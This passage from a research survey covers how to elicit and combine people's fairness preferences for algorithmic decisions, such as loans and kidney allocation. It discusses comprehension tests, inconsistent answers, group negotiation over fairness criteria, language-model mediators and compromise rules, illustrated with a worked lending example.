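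People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school. Participants who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers and those who agreed averaged 5.5. In the second survey, the correlation between understanding a rule and disliking it was weak, at 0.11.

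Scores were also low in a newer test of understanding. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing four fairness measures for a system that recommends vacancies. The median score was 39.6 per cent before they used the dashboard and 43.2 per cent afterwards. Most of the marks were for questions about the dashboard's combined fairness score, so the test is weaker evidence of how well people understood the separate measures.

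Forty-two of the 70 participants correctly named the group that fared worst, but test scores did not predict who would do so. The dashboard displayed the worst scores prominently, so people could find the group without knowing what the measures meant. How well participants felt they understood the tool correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26).

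Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short quizzes into such tools and giving more weight to people who understand the measures. This weighting could silence the people a lender most needs to hear from, since Saha and colleagues found that less educated people scored lower. A lender could instead respond to a wrong answer with a better explanation.

### Answers that change

Comparisons between two people are easier to understand than error rates, but people don't always answer the same comparison the same way. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled.

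The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. Participants departed from their usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time on three easy comparisons, but 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three controversial ones. The reported averages and spreads imply that a person asked the same controversial question twice would give different answers about one time in five.

People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. They were also less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar priority. This fits the assumption in Olson and colleagues' algorithm that people make more mistakes on close calls. But close calls also reveal the most about a person's weights, and a binary search like Hiranandani and colleagues' uses closer and closer ones.

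To see how changed answers affect fitted models, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable with so few answers per session. Even when simulated participants followed one fixed rule perfectly, the models agreed on only 89 per cent, so people's inconsistency may explain about 9 of the 20 points of disagreement. Models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. The gap between 73 and 80 per cent somewhat understates how much more people differ from one another than from themselves, because the models of different people drew on all their sessions and so were less noisy.

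Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Individual models had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the 147 for whom both were stable. Better modelling could not close this gap entirely, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would not repeat.

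Participants whose answers were more stable came to rely on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. A designer should follow their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second, but can't tell which explanation is right from the choices alone.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tries to sort inconsistent answers by cause, using 44 cases in which someone gave different ratings to the same response from a language model. It classifies 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion, 14 as preferences formed while answering, and only one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. People may have firmer views about who should get a kidney or a loan, so these proportions may not apply to those decisions.

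### Reasoning that a formula misses

Most of the fitted models assume that people add up weighted characteristics. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation and found that many reasoned differently. Ten used cut-offs or other non-linear rules. Three people considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others ignored small differences, counted the points in each patient's favour, or decided on a single characteristic. Some gave weight only to young dependents.

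A small example shows why a linear model cannot represent the "any dependents" rule. Let d be the weight on each dependent and y the positive weight on each year of life gained. Suppose someone makes two choices:

- A patient with one dependent who would gain 10 years, over a patient with none who would gain 15. This requires d + 10y > 15y, so d > 5y.
- A patient with one dependent who would gain 11 years, over a patient with two who would gain 10. This requires d + 11y > 2d + 10y, so d < y.

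No weights satisfy both conditions, although the person has applied a clear rule consistently. An algorithm that assumes linear weights would have to treat one of the choices as a mistake.

Linear models can still predict most answers. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that first transforms each characteristic, for instance with a cut-off, and then adds up the results. On data from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, it predicted 90 per cent of the answers held back from training, while a standard linear model predicted 90 per cent in one study and 89 in the other. For simulated participants who followed rules like those from the interviews, the new model predicted 89 per cent of answers and the linear one 85 per cent.

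A model can therefore predict someone's answers to randomly chosen comparisons accurately and still be wrong about their reasoning. But what people tell an interviewer may not be what drove their choices. Two of the three comparisons in the interviews were ones on which earlier participants had often changed their answers, so people might hesitate less in everyday cases.

Some fairness notions cannot be recovered by any model from comparisons of one person with another. A regulator's choice between giving a loan to Alice or to Bob depends on who else gets one. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that such choices can carry no information about certain priorities for the rule as a whole, even if the researcher knows that people might hold them. Asking people to compare whole decision rules avoids this problem, but they then have to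 understand the rules' error rates.

### People who decline to choose

Most studies also make people answer when they would rather not. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 15 questions about who should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

In the group that had to choose, 83 per cent of votes went to the more popular patient. In the other group, the figure was 89 per cent if coin flips were excluded and 77 per cent if each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. Neither figure matches 83 per cent, so a researcher cannot assume that undecided people would have voted like everyone else or at random. If the two groups held similar views, about 71 per cent of the undecided answers would have gone to the popular patient under a forced choice.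 But the statistical test treated each person's answers as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result.

Forced choices can also turn a trivial difference into a firm rule. Participants who had to choose between two patients, differing only in whether they had three or four drinks a week, overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker. When people could flip a coin instead, most did.

People who choose a coin flip may think that the patients are too similar, that both deserve the kidney, or that each is better in some respect. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted five models of indecision to people's answers, and none was best for everyone. Offering separate options for these reasons would help distinguish them. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report conflict or indifference also considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their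 preferences. Real participants might use these options to avoid hard questions, which would leave the algorithm with less information.

### What better methods can repair

Some algorithms tolerate wrong answers. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) covers people who answer a repeated question inconsistently. The method in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) allows a set share of answers to be wrong, such as 10 in 100. By Pardeshi and colleagues' formula, random mistakes in 14 per cent of answers only roughly double the number of comparisons required.

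Asking the same question again also helps. If a person gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 95 per cent of the time. But repetition cannot help if the person is evenly torn, and it does not correct a wrong model. In an example from the paper on wrong answers, assuming the wrong form of preference rules out the person's true preference. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) similarly warns that the benefit of choosing each question based on earlier answers depends on the model's assumptions and on how much people's answers vary.

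Researchers can also ask the same question in two formats. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares people's choices between risky options with the values they assign to those options. Simple data looked consistent with stable preferences, but richer data showed substantial inconsistency. A mismatch may still come from the statistical assumptions rather than the people.

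People may also not have thought about the question before, a problem that deliberation before answering addresses. While explaining their reasons, four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about which characteristics mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours should be irrelevant, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Discussion may produce more considered answers, but an interviewer can also lead people towards a view, so researchers should record answers before and after the discussion.

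### A design for an elicitation study

Suppose the lender recruits 200 applicants and shows each of them 40 comparisons. It uses 24 to fit a model and holds back 10 to test it. The other 6 are repeats from the first 24.

| Part | What the lender does | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | Asks about worked examples, then explains again and retests after a wrong answer | Misunderstood criteria |
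| Reasons | Asks which facts should matter, before and after the comparisons | Views formed while answering, and factors missing from the model |
| Random order and framing | Shuffles questions and positions; describes good borrowers as "refused" to half the participants and "approved" to the rest | Answers that depend on presentation |
| Undecided options | Offers "equally good", "cannot decide" and "neither is acceptable" | Preferences created by forced choice |
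| Repeated items | Shows six comparisons twice in the session | Momentary inconsistency |
| Held-out comparisons | Tests predictions on ten new comparisons, half of them chosen because rival models disagree | A wrong model of the person's reasoning |
| Delayed retest | Repeats the six comparisons and the comprehension check two weeks later | Changed views and forgotten explanations |
| Review of the fitted rule | Shows what the rule would do to a whole group of applicants | Priorities that comparisons between persons miss |

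The applicants' rule from the earlier lending example would make a good comprehension question, because it approves fewer people in B but refuses the same share of good borrowers in both neighbourhoods. Someone who says it refuses good borrowers more often in B has confused error rates with approval rates. The lender should keep the answers of people who still get this wrong after a second explanation, and report the results with and without those answers.

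The repeated questions help in interpreting the other results. If 10 per cent of answers change within a session and 11 per cent after two weeks, the changes are probably noise. If 25 per cent change after two weeks, some people have probably changed their views, and the lender should ask them why. Repeated questions also show how accurate a model could be. If people give the same answer to 82 per cent of them, even a perfect model could predict at most about 90 per cent of their answers to equally difficult new questions.

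With 100 participants per version, the lender has a good chance of detecting a framing effect only if it shifts answers by about 20 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point shift would take about 400 participants per version.

The lender should also decide in advance how to respond to each failure. If applicants split 53 to 47 on a comparison, as happened with one of Boerstler and colleagues' comparisons, the lender could require the same majority in the retest before building the result into a rule.

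## Interviews and group negotiation over fairness

When applicants split almost evenly on a question, surveying more of them will only confirm the split. A lender can instead ask people to explain their answers, or bring them together to see what they will concede. Such studies are small, but participants can give reasons, reject the question or propose a compromise the researchers hadn't thought of.

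### Why people accept or refuse a criterion

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed eight social workers or social work students and four parents about a tool that predicts which children are at high risk of abuse or neglect. For each of five attributes, including the child's age and the family's race, participants said whether a fair algorithm should ignore it, satisfy demographic parity or have equal error rates across groups. They endorsed equal error rates 67 per cent of the time, demographic parity 43 per cent and ignoring the attribute 42 per cent.

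The interviews show that these percentages mix answers to different questions. Some participants thought the researchers were asking whether demographic parity is enough to make the algorithm fair. Others thought they were asking whether fairness requires parity, or whether designers should force the algorithm to achieve it. One parent said no because balancing the rates to look fair would mean "manipulating the situation". Someone can see a gap between racial groups as a warning sign and still oppose closing it by altering predictions. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, that person might have picked the algorithm with the larger gap as more discriminatory, an answer that matches demographic parity.

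Support for equal error rates was also conditional. Participants wanted accuracy to be high and equal, but most of those who discussed making predictions worse for one group to match another objected to it. Exact equality can require this, as it did in Matsui Smola and Smola's trials. A designer who took the 67 per cent as unconditional support for equal error rates could choose a method that many of those participants reject.

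Participants also compared 14 pairs of cases and all agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people gave priority to the younger child and five treated the cases equally. Some called a prediction unfair because they thought it was wrong about one child, without comparing that child to anyone else. An algorithm like Bechavod's cannot use such an objection because it learns from pairs that an auditor reports.

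People's reasons can also change with the setting. Webb, Davoust and colleagues, in *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of 'Fairer' Algorithms*, collected 72 responses online and 34 in three focus groups. In one scenario, a university had to assign 48 computer science students to elective courses. In the other, it had to assign medical students to the specialisms that would shape their careers. Participants chose among five algorithms:

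1. Students choose in order of their grades.
2. The algorithm maximises total satisfaction.
3. The algorithm applies maximin to the students' satisfaction.
4. The algorithm maximises total satisfaction, giving more weight to students with better grades.
5. The algorithm finds the maximin level, then maximises the grade-weighted total without letting anyone fall below that level.

The third and fifth algorithms, which guarantee everyone a minimum, received 77 per cent of the choices. Participants were evenly split on whether grades should count, but many gave them more weight for medical specialisms. Long focus group discussions did not bring people closer to consensus. In the two Austrian groups, most people opposed using grades and cited their school system's principle of leaving no one behind. A few respondents rejected the whole exercise, and one wrote, "That's nothing one can decide by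 algorithm!"

### Three teams and a credit model

Luo and colleagues went further and asked people to negotiate. They recruited 18 people with no background in AI and showed them a model that rates applicants' credit as good or bad, trained on 1,000 German records. In an hour-long individual session, each person used an interactive tool to explore eight criteria, ranked their top three and set limits on how much unfairness they would accept. Five of the criteria were demographic parity, predictive parity, equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates, and both error rates equal. The other three were:

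- **Conditional parity.** Approval rates are equal among people who share some legitimate feature L, such as the same type of job: P(D = 1 | G = A, L = l) = P(D = 1 | G = B, L = l) for every l.
- **Counterfactual fairness.** The decision stays the same if the applicant's gender, age group or foreign-worker status changes and nothing else does. (The original definition also lets other features change as a result.)
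- **Consistency.** Each applicant gets the same prediction as the five most similar applicants.

Seven people ranked conditional parity first, six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency. The counts for counterfactual fairness and consistency both include two people who ranked them equally. One person put equal false negative rates first, and another put equality of both error rates first. Nobody put demographic parity first. The largest gap people would accept between groups also varied widely, from 0 to 30 percentage points, with an average of 9. For subgroups such as women under 25, the average was 13.

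The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences. One person did not attend, which left Team 3 with five. Each team had an hour to agree unanimously on a criterion, without help from the researchers.

| Team | How it negotiated | What it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrowed the list by majority vote, then split three to three and discussed reasons | Conditional parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness if someone complains |
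| 2 | Explained preferences in turn, but nobody moved, and a vote failed for lack of unanimity | Conditional parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness and consistency |
| 3 | Debated, with one person leading each side | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional parity for subgroups |

In Team 1, one member objected that group criteria can favour one of two people with the same income because of her group. Another replied that only a selfish person would choose individual fairness. They reached a compromise. Awarding three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third would have selected only conditional parity, although half of the 18 participants had ranked an individual fairness criterion first.

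All three teams may have combined criteria partly because they were instructed to reconcile everyone's preferences, and adding a criterion is easier than persuading someone to give one up. Three teams is also a very small sample. If only half of all such teams would combine criteria, three out of three would still do so one time in eight.

### Combinations without a negotiation

People also combine criteria when they work alone. In the follow-up study, *I think this is fair*, 30 people without AI expertise each spent nearly two hours assessing a model trained on the same credit data. The researchers analysed 26 of them and left out the other four, who judged fairness by whether the model used information about an applicant's ability to repay, a criterion the tool could not represent.

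Participants chose which features mattered for fairness, then picked a criterion and a limit for each. They selected 19 of the 20 features at least once. Fifteen people included whether the applicant had given a telephone number, which anti-discrimination law does not cover. Participants' reasons help explain the earlier finding that people switch criteria between features. Many chose counterfactual fairness for age and telephone because they thought neither should affect the result. For foreign-worker status, some wanted both error rates equal so that the rule would be fair to people with good credit and to people with bad credit.

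The 26 participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a criterion, and 28 of these used a criterion the participant had devised. Most of these custom criteria combined two from the list, such as counterfactual fairness and equal false negative rates. The limits participants set on the standard criteria averaged 6 per cent for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2 per cent for equal error rates between foreign workers and others. AI developers often allow gaps of 10 per cent. These figures are not fully comparable, because a limit on the share of decisions that change is different from a limit on the gap between groups. Participants also set their limits without seeing how accurate a model that met them would be.

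### Whether the combinations can work

The teams chose criteria but did not build a model that satisfied them, and a model can meet one criterion while failing another. Suppose 100 young men and 100 young women with skilled jobs apply for loans, and the lender approves everyone with savings above a cut-off. Seventy of the men and 50 of the women qualify. The rule meets counterfactual fairness because changing an applicant's gender changes no decision. But if job is the legitimate feature, the rule fails conditional parity because the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. One of Luo and colleagues' participants noticed something similar in the credit model, where changing a person's age group made little difference, yet the age groups had different results.

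The lender could close the gap by lowering the savings cut-off for women until it approves 20 more of them, all of whom it would refuse if they were men. Suppose 12 of the refused men also have savings between the two cut-offs, so they would get a loan if they were women. Changing the applicant's gender would then alter 32 of the 200 decisions. If the lender instead lowers the women's cut-off just enough to approve eight more, and five refused men have savings between the cut-offs, changing gender would alter 13 decisions.

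| Rule | Men and women approved | Gap | Decisions unaffected by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off | 70 / 50 | 20 points | 100% |
| Slightly lower cut-off for women | 70 / 58 | 12 points | 93.5% |
| Much lower cut-off for women | 70 / 70 | 0 | 84% |
| Approve a random 60 from each group | 60 / 60 | 0 | 100% |

The lottery shows that the two criteria are logically compatible, but it doesn't take savings into account and would probably lead to more defaults. The slightly lower cut-off would meet the individual limits of only two of the 18 participants, although it looks like a reasonable compromise and meets their average limits. Those averages were a gap of 13 points between subgroups and at least 92 per cent of decisions unaffected, and they hide the disagreement that the teams were supposed to resolve.

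Applying the criteria in sequence can delay the conflict between them without resolving it. Under Team 1's plan, the lender would close the gap by setting a much lower cut-off for women, then reconsider anyone who complains. If the 12 men between the cut-offs all complain and get loans, the lender will have approved 82 men and 70 women, which reopens a gap of 12 points. Under Team 3's plan, the lender starts with the same cut-off for everyone and finds a 20-point gap. Changing women's cut-off to close that gap would mean abandoning the first criterion.

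The lender could also treat savings as a legitimate feature. The original rule would then meet both criteria, because men and women with the same level of savings would have equal approval rates, but it would still approve 70 men and 50 women. One participant in the individual sessions had raised this problem, noting that credit history and employment may depend on age. A team can therefore agree on conditional parity but disagree about which features to condition on.

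*I think this is fair* suggests three ways to combine criteria: require all of them, weight them, or rank them. Requiring all of them may leave no useful rule. Weighting them allows a large improvement on one criterion to outweigh a violation of another. A strict ranking uses the lower criterion only to choose among rules that already meet the higher one. The fifth algorithm in Webb and colleagues' study works this way, rewarding grades only after securing the minimum for everyone. It always has a solution, and rewarding grades can't undo the minimum. A strict version of Team 3's agreement would look for the smallest gap among rules that ignore gender, so members who care most about the gap would know in advance that some of it may remain.

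### Who took part and who spoke

*Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (Nakao and Yokota, 2023) divides stakeholders into experts inside the organisation, direct recipients of decisions, people affected indirectly, and regulators. Both credit studies included only potential direct recipients. Cheng and colleagues interviewed social workers and parents separately. They recruited the parents through social media and parent groups, rather than specifically from families that an agency had investigated. About 80 per cent of Webb and colleagues' participants had technical backgrounds.

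So none of these negotiations was between an applicant and a credit officer who could refuse to change the rule. Agreement may be harder to reach when one side controls the outcome. Nakao and Yokota report that in earlier workshops, data scientists wanted information about sensitive attributes such as gender, while loan officers wanted to flag attributes they thought the model should not use.

Some people speak more than others, even in a group of equals. In Team 3, two members led the debate, and the team adopted the order that one of them had argued for. Three of the five members had favoured counterfactual fairness from the start, so a vote might have produced the same result. But when agreement must be unanimous, it is hard to tell whether a quiet member was persuaded or just stopped objecting.

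### Language models as mediators

Luo and colleagues doubt that their negotiation tools would work for very large groups. A language model can read far more opinions than a human mediator. It could also explain the criteria, which nine participants in *I think this is fair* said took considerable time and effort to understand.

The best-known mediator of this type is the Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

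1. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. Members rank these statements and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to draft a revision.

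*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports tests with 5,734 participants, who preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference at just over 56 per cent. Groups were less divided after using the AI, but not after only sharing opinions.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that participants rated statements instead of reasoning with one another, so their approval does not show that they took in other people's reasons. A broad statement also wouldn't tell a lender which rule people support. Everyone might endorse the statement that similar applicants deserve similar treatment and no group should suffer, even if they support different rules from the table above. To find out whether they agree, the lender would have to ask them to endorse a specific rule and its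 consequences.

A newer experiment tested mediation on dividing real money. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people in groups of three to help divide $7,200 between charities. Each person proposed a division, discussed it with the group for five minutes and then proposed another. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, groups had a facilitator that summarised the discussion in one round, a facilitator that asked probing questions in another, and no facilitator in a third.

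Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, because the median agreement score after the first round was already 91 out of 100, and groups that agreed more had more influence over the final donation. But the facilitators did affect where the money went. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues suggest that by repeating an unusual proposal, a facilitator can make it an anchor for the discussion. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the experiment used small, fast models from 2025, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones. A model that explains fairness criteria could similarly influence people through the examples it chooses.

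Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. In the transcripts, however, participation was about as uneven with a facilitator as without one. The variance in how often group members spoke was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summarising one and 2.1 with the questioning one. A lender that judged a mediator by satisfaction surveys would miss both the shift in money and the unchanged inequality in speaking.

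### What happens to minority views

The Habermas Machine initially weighted minority opinions in proportion to the minority's size, then gave them more than proportional weight after the round of criticism. Tessler and colleagues, who include its developers, point out that designers can change the voting rule to give minorities more influence.

Minorities fared worse when models summarised many opinions at once. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model tested represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. These summaries did not go through the Habermas Machine's predicted vote or round of criticism.

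A mediator can also pass on a minority's view without getting anyone to listen to it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups with unequal power among members. Dissenters who used an AI to voice their views anonymously felt disregarded by the group. They were more satisfied when the AI generated its own counterarguments. Anonymity may protect a junior credit officer from a manager, but it also prevents the officer from claiming an argument as their own or defending it in person.

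*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) aims to give minorities a provable guarantee. It treats writing a statement as a series of choices about the next piece of text and scores each choice with a separate language model for each participant. One version seeks the maximin outcome, which makes the lowest participant's score as high as possible. Another seeks a lottery over statements in the core, meaning that no subgroup could make all its members better off by using only its proportional share of the probability. Both guarantees apply to the models' scores, so they may not hold for a participant whose model misrepresents her views.

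## How candidate algorithms are tested and compared

A lender choosing an algorithm therefore has to test the whole process, from the first question to the final decision. *Fair Agents* (2026), a framework for personalised systems with several stakeholders, notes that the field still lacks a broad, systematic comparison of voting methods. Such a comparison could use eight criteria, each with its own test.

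| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Questions per person | Count the answers needed before more answers stop improving the predictions |
| Agreement with held-out answers | Predict answers kept out of training, and compare the result with how often people repeat their own answers |
| Loss for each stakeholder | Compare the person's score under the chosen rule with their score under the feasible rule they like best |
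| Pareto efficiency | Search for a feasible rule that is better for someone and worse for nobody |
| Protection of minorities | Compare how often a group gets its way with its share of the population |
| Sensitivity to rescaling | Triple one person's scores and see whether the decision changes |
| Resistance to misreporting | Find the most that one person can gain by answering dishonestly |
| Explanation to the losing side | Explain the result to a random half of the people who lost, then test whether they understand and accept it |

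### What the tests involve

The lender should report losses person by person. In the earlier example with three policies, policy A has a lower average loss than policy C (0.13 against 0.18), but the newcomer bears all of policy A's loss. *Fair Agents* calls this kind of loss "fairness regret".

Pareto efficiency needs its own test because some fairness scores get worse when a person gains. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives the example of two parties who start with 1 unit each. Raising one party to 2 units harms nobody, but it lowers a score based on the Gini coefficient and leaves the maximin score unchanged.

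To measure how minorities fare, Baharav and colleagues divide each person's agreement with the collective ranking by that person's share of the population. A result below 1 means that the person gets less than their share. The researchers compared five rules on preferences from the Moral Machine, a kidney study and a food donation service. All five did about equally well on the original data, where participants mostly agreed.

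The rules' scores diverged once the researchers kept only the two most divisive features. In the kidney data, the score for the worst-placed participant was then 3.3 under the angular mean, 11 under Borda and 76 under Proportional Sequential Borda, which fills the ranking one place at a time and, after each choice, reduces the weight of the people who supported it. When the researchers selected groups that disagreed even more sharply, Borda's score often fell to around 1 or below. A lender whose pilot participants happen to agree should therefore repeat the test on the subjects that divide them.

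Rescaling can matter even after the lender has normalised everyone's answers, because there are several ways to normalise them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' weights after scaling each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and notes that the weights themselves could be made to add up to 1 instead. Suppose one person cares only about income and another cares equally about income and credit history. The first method gives income 2.4 times the weight of credit history in the average, and the second gives it 3 times.

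A lender can also check how much the result depends on who happened to take part. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) splits the participants at random into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and picks the rule whose two results differ least. A rule that ignored the participants' views would give both groups the same result, so the check is useful only for comparing rules that are already acceptable on other grounds.

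The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) cites a study in which explaining an election result could raise voters' satisfaction and acceptance, especially among those who had done badly. But *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) found that explanations had no clear effect on how well users understood recommendations made to a group.

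Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran a randomised experiment with 181 people on workplace policies such as the minimum wage. All participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some first explored a display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of the experiences behind them. This group rated the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust and understanding, but was not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed. The display showed more about other people's lives than about how the vote worked, so the result may be weak evidence about the effects of explaining an algorithm. A lender should measure understanding separately from acceptance, because a reassuring explanation could lead people to accept a bad rule.

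### Criteria that pull against each other

The clearest conflict is between honest reporting and total welfare. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study systems that learn from several people's comparisons. They call a method ε-strategyproof if nobody can raise their expected utility by more than ε by misreporting, whatever the others do. When ε = 0, nobody can gain by misreporting.

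Existing methods based on the sum or on maximin are provably not strategyproof, meaning that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Under one method that maximises the sum, a single dishonest person can ruin the result for everyone else by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody. However, with k people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options. In some cases, both approaches give terrible results for almost everyone.

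This is a worst case. In the three-policy example, obeying the newcomer gives a total of 1.5 out of a possible 2.0, far more than the guaranteed third. Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that gets round the limit by taking the median of people's estimated weights and allowing for uncertainty in them. Quadrupling the number of comparisons from each person halves the bound on what anyone can gain by lying. The method approaches the best total as both the number of people and the number of comparisons grow, but the proof assumes that a policy can adjust each feature of its results independently. A lender can seldom do that, because approving more people with short credit histories will probably change its default rate too.

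Protecting minorities can also reward them for misstating their priorities. Suppose a 30 per cent minority's priorities point 60° away from the majority's. Under the angular mean, the collective rule moves 18° towards the minority, which wins 30 per cent of the disputes. If the minority pretends to be 120° away, the rule moves 36° and the minority wins 60 per cent of the same disputes.

In Baharav and colleagues' tests, Proportional Sequential Borda protects minorities better than any fixed scoring rule, partly because it adjusts to each batch of cases. That adjustment also makes it harder to explain, since the order of two loan applicants can depend on who else applied that week. A lender using a fixed rule can tell a refused applicant which weights it used and that it used the same ones for everybody.

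Ignoring the scale of scores guards against inflated ones, but it also hides real differences in stakes. Asking fewer questions can also miss concerns. Ali and colleagues' short search, for example, could not have detected a concern about gaps between groups.

### Changing the weights on medical data

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, tested how stakeholders fare when a model gives their criteria different weights. They define eight fairness measures by combining three choices: individuals or groups, people with similar merit or everyone, and all predictions or only those for people who truly qualify. Each measure is a ratio of the disadvantaged group's predicted chances to the other group's. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.8 is a common legal rule of thumb in the United States. Training then minimises

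prediction loss − λ × (weighted sum of the ratios)

where λ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy.

One of their tests used a US survey of medical spending. The model predicted who would make at least ten medical visits in a year, and the groups were white and non-white people. The researchers assigned healthcare providers an individual measure, which compares each person who needed frequent care with someone from the other group in similar physical health. They assigned public health officials a group measure, the ratio of the two groups' average predicted chances. When each party could choose the weights alone and give up at most 5 points of accuracy, providers reached 0.91 on their measure and officials 0.96 on theirs. The table shows three compromises, with losses calculated from those figures.

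| Weights (providers / officials) | Providers' ratio | Officials' ratio | Accuracy | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.69% | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.07% | 0.10 / 0.03 |
| 10 / 90 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.41% | 0.19 / 0.01 |

Accuracy varies by only 0.7 points, and was about 86.6 per cent without any fairness term. The providers' ratio drops by 0.15 between the first setting and the last, ending below 0.8, while the officials gain 0.03. Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that the compromises are "comparatively mild" therefore does not hold for the providers. Negotiators who settled on 50/50 weights because they sounded fair would leave the providers with more than three times the officials' loss. Only the 90/10 setting divides the loss evenly.

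Patient advocacy groups, the third party, could reach 0.98 on their own measure with 86 per cent accuracy. The compromises balance only the other two parties' measures, and the published results don't show how the advocates would fare under these compromises.

Accuracy varied more when the same method was applied to the COMPAS data, ranging from 92.6 to 96.3 per cent. These figures are suspiciously high, because Jung and colleagues' best unconstrained rule for COMPAS defendants was wrong 32 per cent of the time. The newer model may have had access to information that reveals the outcome. Rahman and colleagues also found that when nearly all the weight was on the group measure, adding more could make both measures worse. In those cases training had produced a rule that was not Pareto-efficient, and a lender would discover this only by comparing it with rules trained using similar weights.

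### Comparing compromise rules on loans

Weights are one way to compromise. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compare several others on records from Lending Club, an American loan platform. The system can grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the borrower may repay fully, partly or not at all. For each applicant, the method works as follows:

1. One model predicts the probability of each repayment outcome under each action.
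2. Another model for each party (bank, applicant and regulator) estimates how much that party would value every combination of action and outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The system multiplies values by probabilities to get each party's expected reward from each action.
4. A compromise rule chooses the action.

The rules were maximin, proportional fairness, Nash bargaining, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and an L2 compromise. Kalai–Smorodinsky measures the fraction of the distance each party has moved from its fallback to its ideal, and maximises the smallest fraction. The L2 compromise minimises the straight-line distance from everyone's ideal. In the three-policy example, with fallbacks of zero, both choose policy C. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rewards, which gives the same choice as Nash welfare. It therefore differs from Nash bargaining only when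 some party has a fallback above zero.

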